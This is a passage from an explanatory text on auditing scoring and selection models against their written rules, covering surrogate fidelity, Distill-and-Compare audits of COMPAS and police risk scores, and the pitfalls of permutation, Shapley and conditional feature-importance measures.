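An auditor can therefore calculate each component's expected importance, which is not the same as its stated weight, by writing the published formula as a small program, running it on the real applicants, and measuring the importance of each component in the program's scores. The auditor then measures importance in the selection model in the same way and compares the two sets of figures.

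### Checking each clause against the rest of the rules

An auditor can also get a prediction wrong by misreading the rules, and this may happen often. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) measured the problem in access-control policies, which specify who in an organisation may do what with which records. They studied systems in which a trained model decides on requests, but a fixed list of prohibitions overrides it. Somebody has to write that list from a prose description of the policy.

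In a study by Sarghaleh and Hazrati, one of the two researchers and three language models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) each wrote prohibitions from the prose descriptions of five public policies, without consulting the formal rules. The researchers finalized the wording of each prohibition before checking it against every possible request, up to 794,250 for a single policy. They counted a prohibition as wrong if it forbade even one request that the full set of rules permits.

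Many clauses were wrong even when they faithfully transcribed a written restriction, such as a sentence with "only" or "except". The researcher got 16 of 23 such clauses wrong (70%), and the language models got 18 of 36 (50%), 22 of 38 (58%) and 23 of 35 (66%) wrong. For 15 of the sentences, every writer who attempted a clause got it wrong.

The writers had mostly understood the sentence they were transcribing, but a different rule in the policy permitted 97% of the counterexamples. In one policy, a rule for a bank allows only members of the sales department to send, view or search invoices. The natural clause is "refuse anyone outside sales", which is wrong because another rule, in a different subsection for the same bank, allows auditors to read invoices. The word "only" applied within its own subsection, but the system grants a request if any rule permits it. Limiting each clause to the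 organisation named in its section heading would have fixed only 11 of the 79 wrong clauses.

Sarghaleh and Hazrati also identify a simpler mistake, which is to read a permission as a ban. "The author of an item can read it" lets authors read the item without forbidding anyone else to, but a hasty reader may take it to mean that only the author can. Of the 113 clauses that the language models wrote, 12 covered no possible request. For example, one policy restricts "registered private receivers", but all 16 private receivers in its data are unregistered. Such a clause passes every check because nothing can contradict it, so an auditor should report how many cases each clause covers.

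The restrictions came from only two of the five policies, and Sarghaleh and Hazrati say that their rates do not estimate how common such errors are in general. Selection rules may produce more or fewer of them, but CNPq's rules do contain the cause. The nuclear energy committee requires five articles in the last five years "in all cases, with only one exception", for applicants who have had or adopted a child. CNPq's general criteria add another exception. They extend the assessment period for applicants who lived in an officially declared disaster area, by three times the length of the disaster, and CNPq told applicants in the 2024 call that the general criteria prevail over a committee's own. A four-month disaster would therefore add a year, and a researcher with four articles in the last five years and a fifth published six months before that period would qualify. An auditor who had read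 only the committee's pages would predict that every grant holder outside the child exception has at least five articles from the last five years, and would report this case as a violation.

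## Choosing what to audit: the model, its scores or past decisions

An auditor can test a written rule on the selection model itself, on scores the model has given, or on decisions people have made. Whoever holds the data usually decides which of these the auditor can use. Gouveia and colleagues had only the committee's decisions, and a company that sells a risk score may release past scores but keep the program secret.

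| What the auditor has | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A model that answers queries | How the output changes for any applicant the auditor submits, including rare ones | Whether staff follow the output |
| A file of past scores | Which recorded features reproduce the scores of the people in the file | What the model would do with combinations that the file lacks |
| A file of human decisions | Which recorded features predict the decisions | Whether the unpredictable decisions come from unrecorded facts or from inconsistency |

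### What queries can reveal

*Access Denied* (2025) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor can only query a system and study its output, from white-box access, which includes the model's internal weights. Black-box access can be enough to describe a model well. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made three damaged copies of each. Each copy underestimated risk for a subgroup, reversed the effect of a risk factor, or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could submit any invented patient and see the prediction, but it didn't know which models were damaged.

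The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures involved the same model, whose reversed effect was the smallest. For two undamaged neural networks, Liu and Yang also let the auditor see the weights, which barely improved its descriptions. The descriptions' average R² (the share of the variation in a network's output that a description reproduces) was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

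The auditor also reported many doubtful problems. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% failed the check. Most of those were present in the model but very small, while 15% of the 1,089 could not be found at all. An ordinary script found all 24 flaws, although its writers knew which kinds of flaw to look for. Someone checking a model against written criteria has a similar advantage, because the criteria provide a list of effects to test. That list doesn't cover unstated factors, and the experiment doesn't show how well a language model would find them, because the auditor's instructions also named the three kinds of problem.

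Querying a model shows how the model behaves, but the model may be wrong about people. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the undamaged models. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features.

### Scores and human decisions

A program should give the same score whenever it receives the same inputs. If an auditor has all the inputs and a flexible enough surrogate model, the surrogate's errors should be close to zero. Large errors therefore suggest that the data lack an input or record it wrongly, or that the surrogate has the wrong form. When the decisions are human, errors may also arise because a committee treated identical applications differently. The models in the Brazilian audit predicted some grant levels incorrectly. Their data left out the research proposals, and nobody can tell from the decisions alone how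 much of the error came from that omission and how much from inconsistent judgement.

Yes-or-no decisions also carry less information than scores. Applicants with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both appear in the file as "selected". *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) measured how many more cases an auditor needs without the scores when examining cases one after another to test for unequal treatment of groups. For one model, the auditor needed 2,349 cases on average when it could see only the decisions, and 708 when it could see the model's raw scores. In an easier test of the same model, the averages were 191 and 77.

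A file of scores still covers only the people in it. In the scholarship scheme, the auditor may be unable to separate the effect of income from the effect of district using the file alone. An auditor who can query the model could submit an application for a poor applicant from a rich district.

### Checking that a surrogate is faithful

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its output matches the output of the model it copies. Fidelity differs from accuracy, since a faithful copy of a bad model makes the same mistakes. The auditor should measure fidelity on cases outside the surrogate's training data, using the share of matching decisions, R², or the average squared difference between scores. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of cases from exact equivalence, where the two models give the same answer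 for every possible input. Most audits can measure only agreement on a finite set.

A surrogate can agree with the model on almost every applicant and still miss a rarely applied rule entirely. Suppose a grants model rejects everyone less than two years past the doctorate. Of 5,000 applicants, 100 are below this minimum, and 60 of them would fail on other grounds anyway. A surrogate that lacks the rule but copies everything else perfectly gets only 40 applicants wrong, so it agrees with the model 99.2% of the time. But it agrees on only 60% of the 100 applicants below the minimum, and on none of the 40 whose result depends on the rule. An auditor who trusted the surrogate because of its overall agreement would wrongly report that the model ignores the two-year minimum.

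The stroke models show how easily this can happen. In addition to the language model's descriptions, Liu and Yang fitted a simpler surrogate to each model. Almost none of its 42 terms could represent a rule for a subgroup. The surrogate's R² was at least 0.904 for every model, even though eight of the models underestimated a whole subgroup's risk by enough to turn 50% into 27%. The language model's descriptions were more faithful on average, but they typically had 128 terms, which is a lot to read.

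A surrogate's errors can also be larger near the cut-off, where they matter most to applicants. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a neural network on artificial data with two features and chose 50 points near the cut-off, where the network was almost undecided between two classes. Burger then fitted a logistic regression around each point as a local surrogate and compared its probabilities with the network's. The average squared difference was 0.0536 overall and 0.1094 close to the chosen points, which means the surrogate was typically off by about 23 percentage points overall and 33 near the cut-off.

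The overall figure looked better because it is a weighted average of the errors in each region:

overall error = sum of (share of cases in the region × error in the region).

Only 4.3% of Burger's test cases were close to the chosen points, so the large error there had little effect on the overall error. The size of the gap depends on the artificial data and on using a straight-line surrogate for a curved boundary, but the formula applies to any surrogate.

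The auditor can fix this by reporting fidelity separately for the groups that matter. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes two ways to do this. When one class is rare, as awards usually are, the auditor can calculate fidelity for each class. For a single rule, the auditor can calculate precision, which is the share of cases covered by the rule where the model's answer matches the rule's. In the grants example, the rule "under two years, reject" has a precision of 100%, and the informative cases are the 40 applicants whom the surrogate would have accepted. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends stating what share of test cases the surrogate fits acceptably and marking the regions where it is unreliable, because a single surrogate for the whole population may hide differences in how the model treats groups.

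If a rule makes a difference to only two or three applicants in the file, the finding for that rule should be "undetermined". An auditor who can query the model can create more such cases, but they have to be possible ones. When Burger varied records from a US census dataset by adding random noise to five numerical features, about 73% of the new records broke a physical constraint, mostly because a capital gain or loss became negative. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help, but drawing from similar real records produced no violations.

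Because of the Rashomon effect, even a surrogate with good fidelity everywhere may rely on different features from the model. In another experiment, Burger shuffled columns of the data used to fit local surrogates. The surrogates' average error hardly changed, but the top feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a new sample. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that closely matched neural networks but didn't reproduce the networks' advantage over simpler models. Some predicted the real data worse than linear models trained directly on those data.

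### Distill-and-Compare

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to audit a secret scoring model using only a file of its scores, the real outcomes they were meant to predict, and at least some of the features. "Distillation" means training one model to copy another's output. The new step was to train a second model on the outcomes and compare it with the copy.

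For a lender's credit score, the method works as follows:

1. Check how the score relates to the outcome, and rescale it if necessary. Lenders may stretch the part of the scale that interests them, so that ten points mean more in one place than in another.
2. Train a "mimic model" to reproduce the rescaled scores from the features.
3. Train an "outcome model" of the same type, on the same people and features, to predict who defaulted.
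4. Subtract one model's curve for each feature from the other's, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

Both models have to be of a type that people can read and compare. Tan and colleagues used additive models, in which the prediction is a sum:

prediction = constant + *h*₁(age) + *h*₂(income) + *h*₃(earlier defaults) + …

Each *h* is a curve that can take almost any shape, and the auditor can add terms for pairs of features. When the outcome is yes or no, the model converts the sum into a probability, as logistic regression does. If both models are accurate and the mimic model's curve for age is higher than the outcome model's at 25, the lender's score assigns 25-year-olds more risk than their defaults justify.

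The outcome model helps to interpret a flat curve in the mimic model. If income clearly predicts default in the outcome model but its curve in the mimic model is flat, the score apparently didn't use a signal that was in the data. If both curves are flat, the income data may be too poor to predict anything.

Selection programmes often can't make this comparison. A foundation learns whether its scholars finish their degrees, but may never find out what happened to the applicants it rejected. It can still fit a mimic model to the scores of all the applicants, but it won't have the second set of curves.

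### Checks against known answers

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose formula they knew. Other researchers had proposed a simple way to score how likely it was that someone stopped by New York police was carrying a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues used this formula to score 126,457 stops from 2012, then fitted a mimic model with 40 features. The mimic recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other features a weight of zero.

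This was an easy test because the formula was additive, the scores contained no errors and every variable it used was in the file. An ordinary linear model also reproduced the scores perfectly.

A harder test used a real score calculated by Chicago police, which ran from 0 to 500 and estimated a person's risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender. According to the data page for the Chicago Police Department's *Strategic Subject List*, the algorithm ranked people with criminal records on eight attributes, which did not include race or sex. Tan and colleagues deliberately gave the mimic model all sixteen features in the published file. Its curves varied for the eight features that the police said they had used and were flat for the other eight. The outcome model found a signal in those other eight, so the flat curves were not due to uninformative data.

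The mimic model reproduced the scores with a typical error of about 17 points on the 500-point scale. A random forest, which is harder to read, had a typical error of 14, so some combination of features probably affected the score in a way that the additive curves missed.

The Chicago newspaper South Side Weekly reported that Wernick, the score's designer, removed gang affiliation from a later version after finding that it had little impact. A mimic model of the earlier version might have shown a nearly flat curve for gang affiliation, and an auditor might have wrongly reported that the formula did not include it.

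### COMPAS and the test for missing features

COMPAS is a commercial system that US courts and prisons use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Tan and colleagues applied their method to these data without knowing which features COMPAS uses.

The two models agreed about previous offences but differed in other respects. Compared with the outcomes, the mimic model assigned too much risk to African Americans and women, and too little to white people and men. It also gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while the outcome model gave them the highest. Tan and colleagues warn that past discrimination may have biased the outcomes, and that some groups were small. Only 3% of the sample were aged 18 to 20.

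A more basic problem was that the mimic model was typically off by two points on a scale of 1 to 10. A random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a small sample was not the main cause. The file probably lacked something that COMPAS uses.

The missing-feature test compares the errors of the mimic model and the outcome model, which can reveal that the auditor's data lacks a feature the score uses. If a lender's score uses missed rent payments but the auditor's file does not record them, the mimic model will predict too little risk for people who have missed payments, and the outcome model will underestimate their defaults. Both models therefore tend to make large errors on the same people, and the sizes of their errors are positively correlated.

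For COMPAS, the correlation had a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.13. It was close to zero for the Chicago score, the New York formula and a set of loan ratings from the company Lending Club. Tan and colleagues concluded that the ProPublica data probably lack one or more key features.

The test assumes that the missing feature helps to predict the outcome. If the lender's score depended on something useless, such as an applicant's favourite colour, the mimic model would make errors that the outcome model would not, and the correlation would stay near zero. This is a serious gap for an audit of written criteria, because the auditor may be looking for just such an unstated factor that has nothing to do with merit. A positive result isn't conclusive either. If both models miss the same complicated pattern in the recorded features, their errors can be correlated even when no feature is missing.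 The random forest's failure makes this less likely for COMPAS, since random forests can capture complicated patterns.

### The dispute over age in COMPAS

In a guide for practitioners, Northpointe (2011), the company behind COMPAS, gave this formula for the violent-reoffending score:

The score is a weighted sum of five inputs: (age × −*w*) + (age at first arrest × −*w*) + (history of violence × *w*) + (vocation and education × *w*) + (history of noncompliance × *w*).

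Each *w* is a weight that the guide does not disclose. If the formula is taken literally, every extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount.

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reject the COMPAS results of Tan and colleagues. They say that an additive model was probably the right choice, but that the analysis is invalid because so many of COMPAS's inputs are missing from the data. For example, if age is correlated with unrecorded answers about jobs, the model's age curve will include part of the effect of those answers.

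Rudin, Wang and Coker instead plotted score against age and studied only the lowest scores at each age. These should belong to people with no criminal history and the best possible answers to everything else, so that only age separates them. If the scores followed the guide's formula exactly, the lowest points would form a straight line, but they formed a bent one. In the 2018 preprint of their paper, they estimated that each extra year of age lowers the raw score for general reoffending by 0.056 up to the age of 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

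This method assumes that the data include someone with the lowest-risk answers at most ages, and that the effects of the different inputs are additive. Rudin and colleagues could check the first assumption only in part, because they lacked all twelve items on work and education and all ten on substance abuse. Their curve puts the highest risk at age 18, where the mimic model showed a low risk. Outsiders can't tell which is right without the missing inputs or the program.

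Northpointe's representatives, Jackson and Mendoza, replied that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a technical specification. They wrote that the guide was for practitioners and that transformations of variables were beyond its scope. They also objected to a supporting check, in which Rudin and colleagues had removed the age curve from the scores and found that adding age barely improved predictions of what remained. They argued that all the models already included age at first arrest, which could have stood in for age.

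Rudin and colleagues answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the guide prints an equation, which practitioners and reporters could easily take literally. They had also looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. The two sides may mostly agree on the main point, because the passages that Rudin and colleagues quote from the reply dispute the status of the document and do not defend a straight-line effect of age. An auditor who finds that a model departs from a published formula should therefore ask whether the publisher meant the formula as a rule before reporting a violation.

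Northpointe was right about some of the inputs. Rudin and colleagues had found only a weak link between the scores and criminal history, but they had counted charges, and Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests. The link was somewhat clearer with arrests. They had also said COMPAS used 137 variables. The company, by then called equivant, had already objected to this figure in *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different paper, because most items on the questionnaire assess a person's needs and don't affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues acknowledged that the violence score uses at most 26 of the items.

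Northpointe also said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. If so, an agency could test the age formula by changing a defendant's age and reading the new score. Rudin and colleagues had to infer the formula from the lower edge of a scatter plot. They point out that defendants receive only a notice that the calculation is proprietary.

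## Measuring how much a model relies on each criterion

A model may respond strongly to a feature that it could easily do without, because other features contain the same information. Whether the model "relies" on that feature depends on what the auditor means by "relies", and the common measures of feature importance use different definitions. These measures roughly agree when the criteria are unrelated, but they can give conflicting results without any of them being wrong when the criteria overlap, as most of CNPq's do.

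### Four measures

In the formulas below, "error" means a model's average error on cases outside its training data.

Permutation importance leaves the trained model alone and shuffles one column of the data:

importance = error after shuffling the feature − error before.

If the foundation shuffles volunteering hours, each applicant keeps their own marks and income but gets somebody else's hours. An auditor can also measure importance as the fall in AUC, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.82 gives an importance of 0.08. Because the shuffle is random, auditors repeat it and average the results. The average measures how much this particular model's accuracy depends on the values in that column.

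Dropping a feature and retraining, also known as leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, compares two models:

importance = error of a model retrained without the feature − error of the full model.

Retraining a model with one feature removed shows whether it could do as well without that feature. This requires access to the training procedure, so it suits surrogate models better than a vendor's secret program.

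Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the accuracy they achieve as a group. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the formula for *p* features as

importance of *j* = (1/*p*) × Σ [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*p* − 1, |*S*|),

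where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, C(*p* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets of that size, and *v*(*S*) is how far the features in *S* reduce the error below that of a constant prediction. In other words, the features join the model one at a time, and each gets the average improvement it brings over all possible orders of joining. The popular SHAP method applies the same idea to a single prediction. It divides the gap between one applicant's score and the average score among the features, and auditors often average the sizes of these contributions over all applicants. An exact calculation has to cover 2^*p* sets of features, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes. For the 45 attributes in the Brazilian audit that would be about 35 trillion, so software usually approximates.

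Tree models also produce a score of their own as they train. Every split in a tree divides the cases into two groups and lowers the training error:

importance = sum, over all splits on the feature, of (share of cases reaching the split × fall in error there).

Impurity-based importance shows how useful a feature was while the tree was growing, and it requires no extra computation. It can favour features that offer many places to split, such as exact income, over a yes-or-no feature.

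### A worked example with near-duplicate criteria

Suppose the foundation scores its applicants on school marks, a national exam and community service. On each criterion, applicants in the top half get +1 and those in the bottom half get −1, and the final score is the sum. Marks and exam results put 95% of applicants in the same half, which is a correlation of 0.9. Service is unrelated to either. A decision tree with eight leaves, one for each combination, reproduces the scores exactly. With error measured as the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores, the four measures give these results:

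| Measure | School marks | National exam | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dropping and retraining | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Tree's own score | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1 |

Shuffling the marks gives half the applicants a mark with the wrong sign. Each of their scores is off by 2, or 4 when squared, so the mean squared error is 2. A model retrained without marks can mostly infer them from the exam, which leaves an error of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. No other criterion predicts service, so a model retrained without it has an error of 1, the full variance of service.

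The Shapley value for marks is 1.9, the average reduction in error over two cases. Adding marks before the exam reduces the error by 1.9² = 3.61, because marks also supply most of the exam's information. Adding them after the exam reduces it by 0.19.

Marks and exam are equally good for the tree's first split. Whichever it splits on first gets 3.61 and the other gets 0.19, so a second tree could easily reverse the two figures.

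The foundation's rule gives all three criteria equal weight. An auditor using permutation importance would confirm this, but an auditor who dropped features and retrained the model would report that service matters five times as much as marks. An auditor who relied on the tree's own importance scores would report that marks matter 19 times as much as the exam.

Permutation importance can mislead too. If the developers limit the tree to four leaves, it splits on marks and service and never uses the exam. Its error is 0.19, or 4% of the variance in the scores, so hardly anyone would notice. The permutation importance is now 7.22 for marks and zero for the exam. Zero is correct for someone auditing this tree, but it would mislead someone who fitted the tree as a surrogate to find out how the foundation scores people, because the tree uses marks in place of the exam.

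For this smaller tree, the Shapley value depends on how the software fills in the features not yet added to the calculation. The "marginal" version uses values from random applicants and gives the exam zero. The "conditional" version uses values from applicants who match on the features already added, and gives the exam 1.79 and marks 1.82, although the tree does not use the exam. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows more generally that the two versions can differ by any factor when two features are perfectly correlated, so a reported Shapley value means little unless the auditor names the version.

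### Applicants who could not exist

Marks and exam results disagree for 5% of the foundation's applicants, but for half of them after the marks are shuffled. Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that permutation importance misleads mainly because shuffling creates such unusual combinations. In their example, a model includes both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In the grant data, shuffling could create a researcher who finished a doctorate last year and has already supervised 15 doctoral students.

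Training data contain nobody like this, so nothing has taught the model how to score them. Suppose marks and exam results agreed for every applicant. Any formula whose weights for the two add up to 2 would then reproduce the scores perfectly. The permutation importance of a feature in a linear formula is twice its squared weight times its variance, so it could take very different values:

| Weights for marks and exam | Importance of marks | Importance of exam |
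|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 and −8 | 200 | 128 |

Models can learn weights that cancel out, like those in the last row. Ewald and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with two nearly identical features unrelated to the outcome. A linear model with interactions predicted the outcome almost perfectly, but it had also learned to add 0.36 times one of these features and subtract 0.36 times the other. The two terms cancelled for every real case. Shuffling either feature broke the cancellation, so both appeared to matter.

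Hooker and Mentch tested how much this can distort a ranking. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features, five of which had a weight of 1. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked the features correctly. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the features correctly. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, and tree-based audits like the Brazilian one have both.

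Real data can produce more extreme distortions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with interactions to a dataset of Boston house prices. The variance of the prices was about 84, yet the permutation importance of one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, was about 220. When they allowed only plausible combinations of feature values, the importance fell to 0.72. SHAP values were similarly distorted. The property tax rate's contribution to a prediction of 6.0 was 448, and the calculation used implausible predictions as low as −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was barely affected, probably because its predictions are averages of prices in the training data and so can't be that extreme.

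Correlation can therefore make permutation importance too low, because the model gets the same information from correlated criteria, or too high, because the model gives erratic outputs for impossible applicants. An auditor can't tell from the score alone which has happened.

### Conditional importance

One remedy is to replace a feature's values only with values that would be plausible for the same applicant. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) discusses a common way to do this:

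1. Train a helper model to predict the feature from all the others.
2. Calculate how far each applicant's real value lies from the prediction.
3. Shuffle these differences among the applicants and add them to the predictions.
4. Run the original model on the new values and measure how much its error rises.

If a researcher's record suggests about 20 years since the doctorate, the new value might be 17 or 24, but rarely 1. Borgonovo and colleagues found that the procedure could still produce values outside the real range. They avoided this by converting each feature to a bell-shaped scale before the first step and converting it back after the third.

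This removes most of the impossible applicants, but it also changes what is measured. In the foundation's example, conditional importance is 0.38 for marks, 0.38 for the exam and 2 for service. These are exactly twice the results from dropping and retraining, and Hooker and Mentch prove that this relationship holds approximately in any linear model. Both measures capture only what a feature adds to the others, so two criteria that duplicate each other can both look unimportant even if most of the score depends on them.

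Conditional importance is most useful when it is clearly above zero. Ewald and colleagues show that a true value above zero means the feature contains information about the outcome that the other features lack. When features are correlated, permutation importance can also be above zero for a feature that adds no such information. A conditional importance of zero is weaker evidence that the feature adds nothing, because the model may have failed to learn the connection.

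Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that the right measure depends on the purpose. Conditional measures suit someone deciding which data to collect, because they can treat information shared between features as redundant. To credit every feature that carries a signal, the paper proposes converting the correlated features into independent ones, scoring those, and assigning the scores back to the original features. An auditor of written criteria usually has a purpose closer to the second, since a committee that weighs both marks and exam results has followed its rules even if the exam results are redundant.

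### Feature blocks

Another remedy is to treat overlapping features as one block. The auditor shuffles marks and exam results together, so that each applicant receives both from the same donor. This creates no impossible pairs of marks and exam results, and the model can't use one feature to make up for the loss of the other. The block's permutation importance is 7.6, against 2 for service. Dropping both features and retraining worsens the model's performance by 3.8, against 1 for service. Hooker and Mentch say that removing or shuffling pairs of features together, then retraining, is the most reliable diagnostic they know of.

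Someone still has to decide which features belong together. Gouveia and colleagues cite Hooker, Mentch and Zhou among their reasons for using blocks, and built the blocks in four steps.

1. They kept the counts for an attribute's three periods together as a preliminary group. Years since the doctorate has only one value.
2. They calculated the Spearman correlation between every feature in one group and every feature in another. This compares researchers' ranks on the two features, so one person with an enormous citation count has little effect. Two attributes with three periods each give nine correlations.
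3. They kept the largest of these, ignoring the sign, as the correlation between the two groups.
4. They chose the blocks that made the total correlation inside them as large as possible, and allowed no block to contain a pair with a correlation below 0.6.

The last step is known as a clique-partition problem. Let *S*ᵢⱼ be the correlation between groups *i* and *j*, and let *z*ᵢⱼ be 1 if they share a block and 0 if they don't. The computer then has to

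maximise the sum of *S*ᵢⱼ × *z*ᵢⱼ over all pairs,

with *z*ᵢⱼ = 0 wherever *S*ᵢⱼ is below 0.6. A further condition keeps the blocks consistent: *z*ᵢⱼ + *z*ᵢₖ − 1 can't be larger than *z*ⱼₖ. If *i* shares a block with both *j* and *k*, the left side equals 1, so *j* and *k* must share that block too.

Here is an invented case with four attributes:

| Pair | Largest correlation |
|---|---|
| Journal papers and citations | 0.85 |
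| Master's supervisions and years since doctorate | 0.80 |
| Journal papers and years since doctorate | 0.70 |
| Citations and years since doctorate | 0.55 |
| Journal papers and master's supervisions | 0.50 |
| Citations and master's supervisions | 0.40 |

The best solution puts papers and citations in one block and supervisions and years since the doctorate in another, for a total of 1.65. Papers and years since the doctorate have a correlation of 0.70, well above the threshold, but they can't share a block without separating at least one more strongly correlated pair.

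Something similar probably happened in the real data. Gouveia and colleagues report that years since the doctorate was extremely highly correlated with most of the other variables, but the method could put it in only one block, so strong correlations remain between blocks. When the auditors shuffled the block containing the doctorate date, some researchers with decades of publications must have received a recent doctorate. Shuffling in blocks therefore creates fewer impossible researchers but still creates some.

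Using the largest correlation also makes merging easy, since two attributes can end up together because they match in just one period. Counts from more than ten years ago are a likely cause, since they are all close to zero for anyone with a short career. Gouveia and colleagues preferred large blocks because the audit then rejects a criterion only if nothing in its block helps. However, accepting a larger block reveals less about each criterion inside it.

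### Student training or seniority?

The graduate training block passed with every tree-based model in both tasks, but it mixes counts of student training with years since the doctorate, so the result doesn't show which of them made the block important. The written rules list student training as a criterion but use years since the doctorate only to set minimum requirements. The finding is therefore "stated and used" if student training made the block important, and "used but unstated" if years since the doctorate did, beyond those minimums.

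Gouveia and colleagues suggest that supervisions and examination boards build up steadily over a career, which would explain why they grouped with career length. They expected such features to help separate level 1 from level 2 but to be less useful for identifying 1A researchers. However, this block of features passed just as clearly in the 1A task.

Years since the doctorate also predicted the levels well when the models had nothing else to go on. That test can't settle the matter, because career length would predict the levels even if the committee looked only at training, as long as senior people have trained more students. The auditors would need to remove each part of the block separately and retrain:

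| Dropping years since the doctorate | Dropping the training counts | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | No change | Seniority matters beyond training |
| No change | Accuracy falls | Training matters beyond seniority |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Each adds something |
| No change | No change | Undetermined |

Even this table could mislead, because other blocks also reveal career length. Without the doctorate date, the model's input can still include the fact that someone published 30 papers more than ten years ago. The auditors would have to remove those older counts too, or "no change" in the first column would mean very little.

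A simpler check is to compare researchers with careers of similar length, such as those 15 to 17 years past the doctorate. If those at level 1 have more master's students than those at level 2, seniority can't explain the difference. Neither can the eight-year minimum, since everyone in the group has passed it. Ewald and colleagues describe a general version of this check, called relative feature importance, which replaces a feature's values while preserving its relationship with a chosen set of other features (here, just career length). There may be too little data for the comparison, especially at 1A.

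### Indirect influence through proxies

Permutation importance, dropping and retraining, a tree's own score and the marginal Shapley value all miss a factor that reaches the model only through other features. The conditional Shapley value can give such a factor some credit. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, use the example of redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes in segregated cities. Race influenced those decisions only indirectly, with the postcode as its proxy, so shuffling or dropping race would have changed nothing.

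Their method removes a factor's traces from all the other features, then tests the unchanged model on the altered data. To measure the indirect influence of home district on the scholarship model, the foundation would:

1. Divide the applicants by district, say into rich and poor.
2. Adjust every other feature so that its distribution is the same in both groups, while applicants keep their rank within their own group. If the 70th percentile of income is 2,000 in poor districts and 6,000 in rich ones, applicants at that point in either group get 4,000.
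3. Run the model on the adjusted data. The loss of accuracy is the indirect influence of district.

Because this needs no retraining, an auditor can use it on a secret model that answers queries.

Adler and colleagues tested the method on 6,000 artificial cases with a feature A and two exact proxies, 2A and −A. A decision tree that split only on A classified every case correctly. Under an earlier method that measures direct influence, accuracy fell to 50% without A and stayed at 100% without either proxy. Under Adler and colleagues' indirect method, accuracy fell to 50% for A and 53% for each proxy. The direct method correctly shows which column the tree uses, and the indirect method correctly shows that all three columns contain the same information.

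The method adjusts features one at a time, so it can miss traces of a factor that exist only in combinations of features. A low result therefore does not prove that the factor has no influence. A high result is also ambiguous. Publications and supervisions naturally accumulate over a career, so removing every trace of career length from the Brazilian data would even out those counts too. Accuracy would probably fall sharply even if the committee had never looked at anyone's doctorate date. Indirect influence is therefore more useful for factors that should not affect the result, such as home district, than for separating two legitimate criteria.

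Even if the model uses the factor itself, proxies for the factor can hide that use. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that SHAP divides the credit between a protected attribute, such as race, and features correlated with it, so the attribute's own share may look harmless.

An auditor concerned about unequal results can measure how much each feature affects the gap between groups instead of how much it affects accuracy. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, retrain a model with a feature shuffled or removed and record how the gap changes. In their simulation, five of ten features affected the outcome, and two of those five were also related to a protected group. Both shuffling and removal identified those two. The foundation could use the same approach to find which criterion contributes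 most to any difference in award rates between rich and poor districts.

### How certain an importance score is

Importance scores vary with the applicants in the test data, the random shuffles and the training run. Auditors often estimate this variation by retraining on many random subsets of the data and measuring the spread of the results. Because the subsets overlap, the results are more alike than independent results would be, and ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for the statistical language R, warns that such intervals are not valid and offers the Nadeau–Bengio correction, which makes them better but still imperfect. Suppose an auditor repeats the analysis 15 times, training on two-thirds of the data and testing on the rest. The correction multiplies the variance of the scores by 1/15 + 1/2 instead of 1/15, where 1/2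 is the ratio of test cases to training cases. This makes the interval almost three times as wide.

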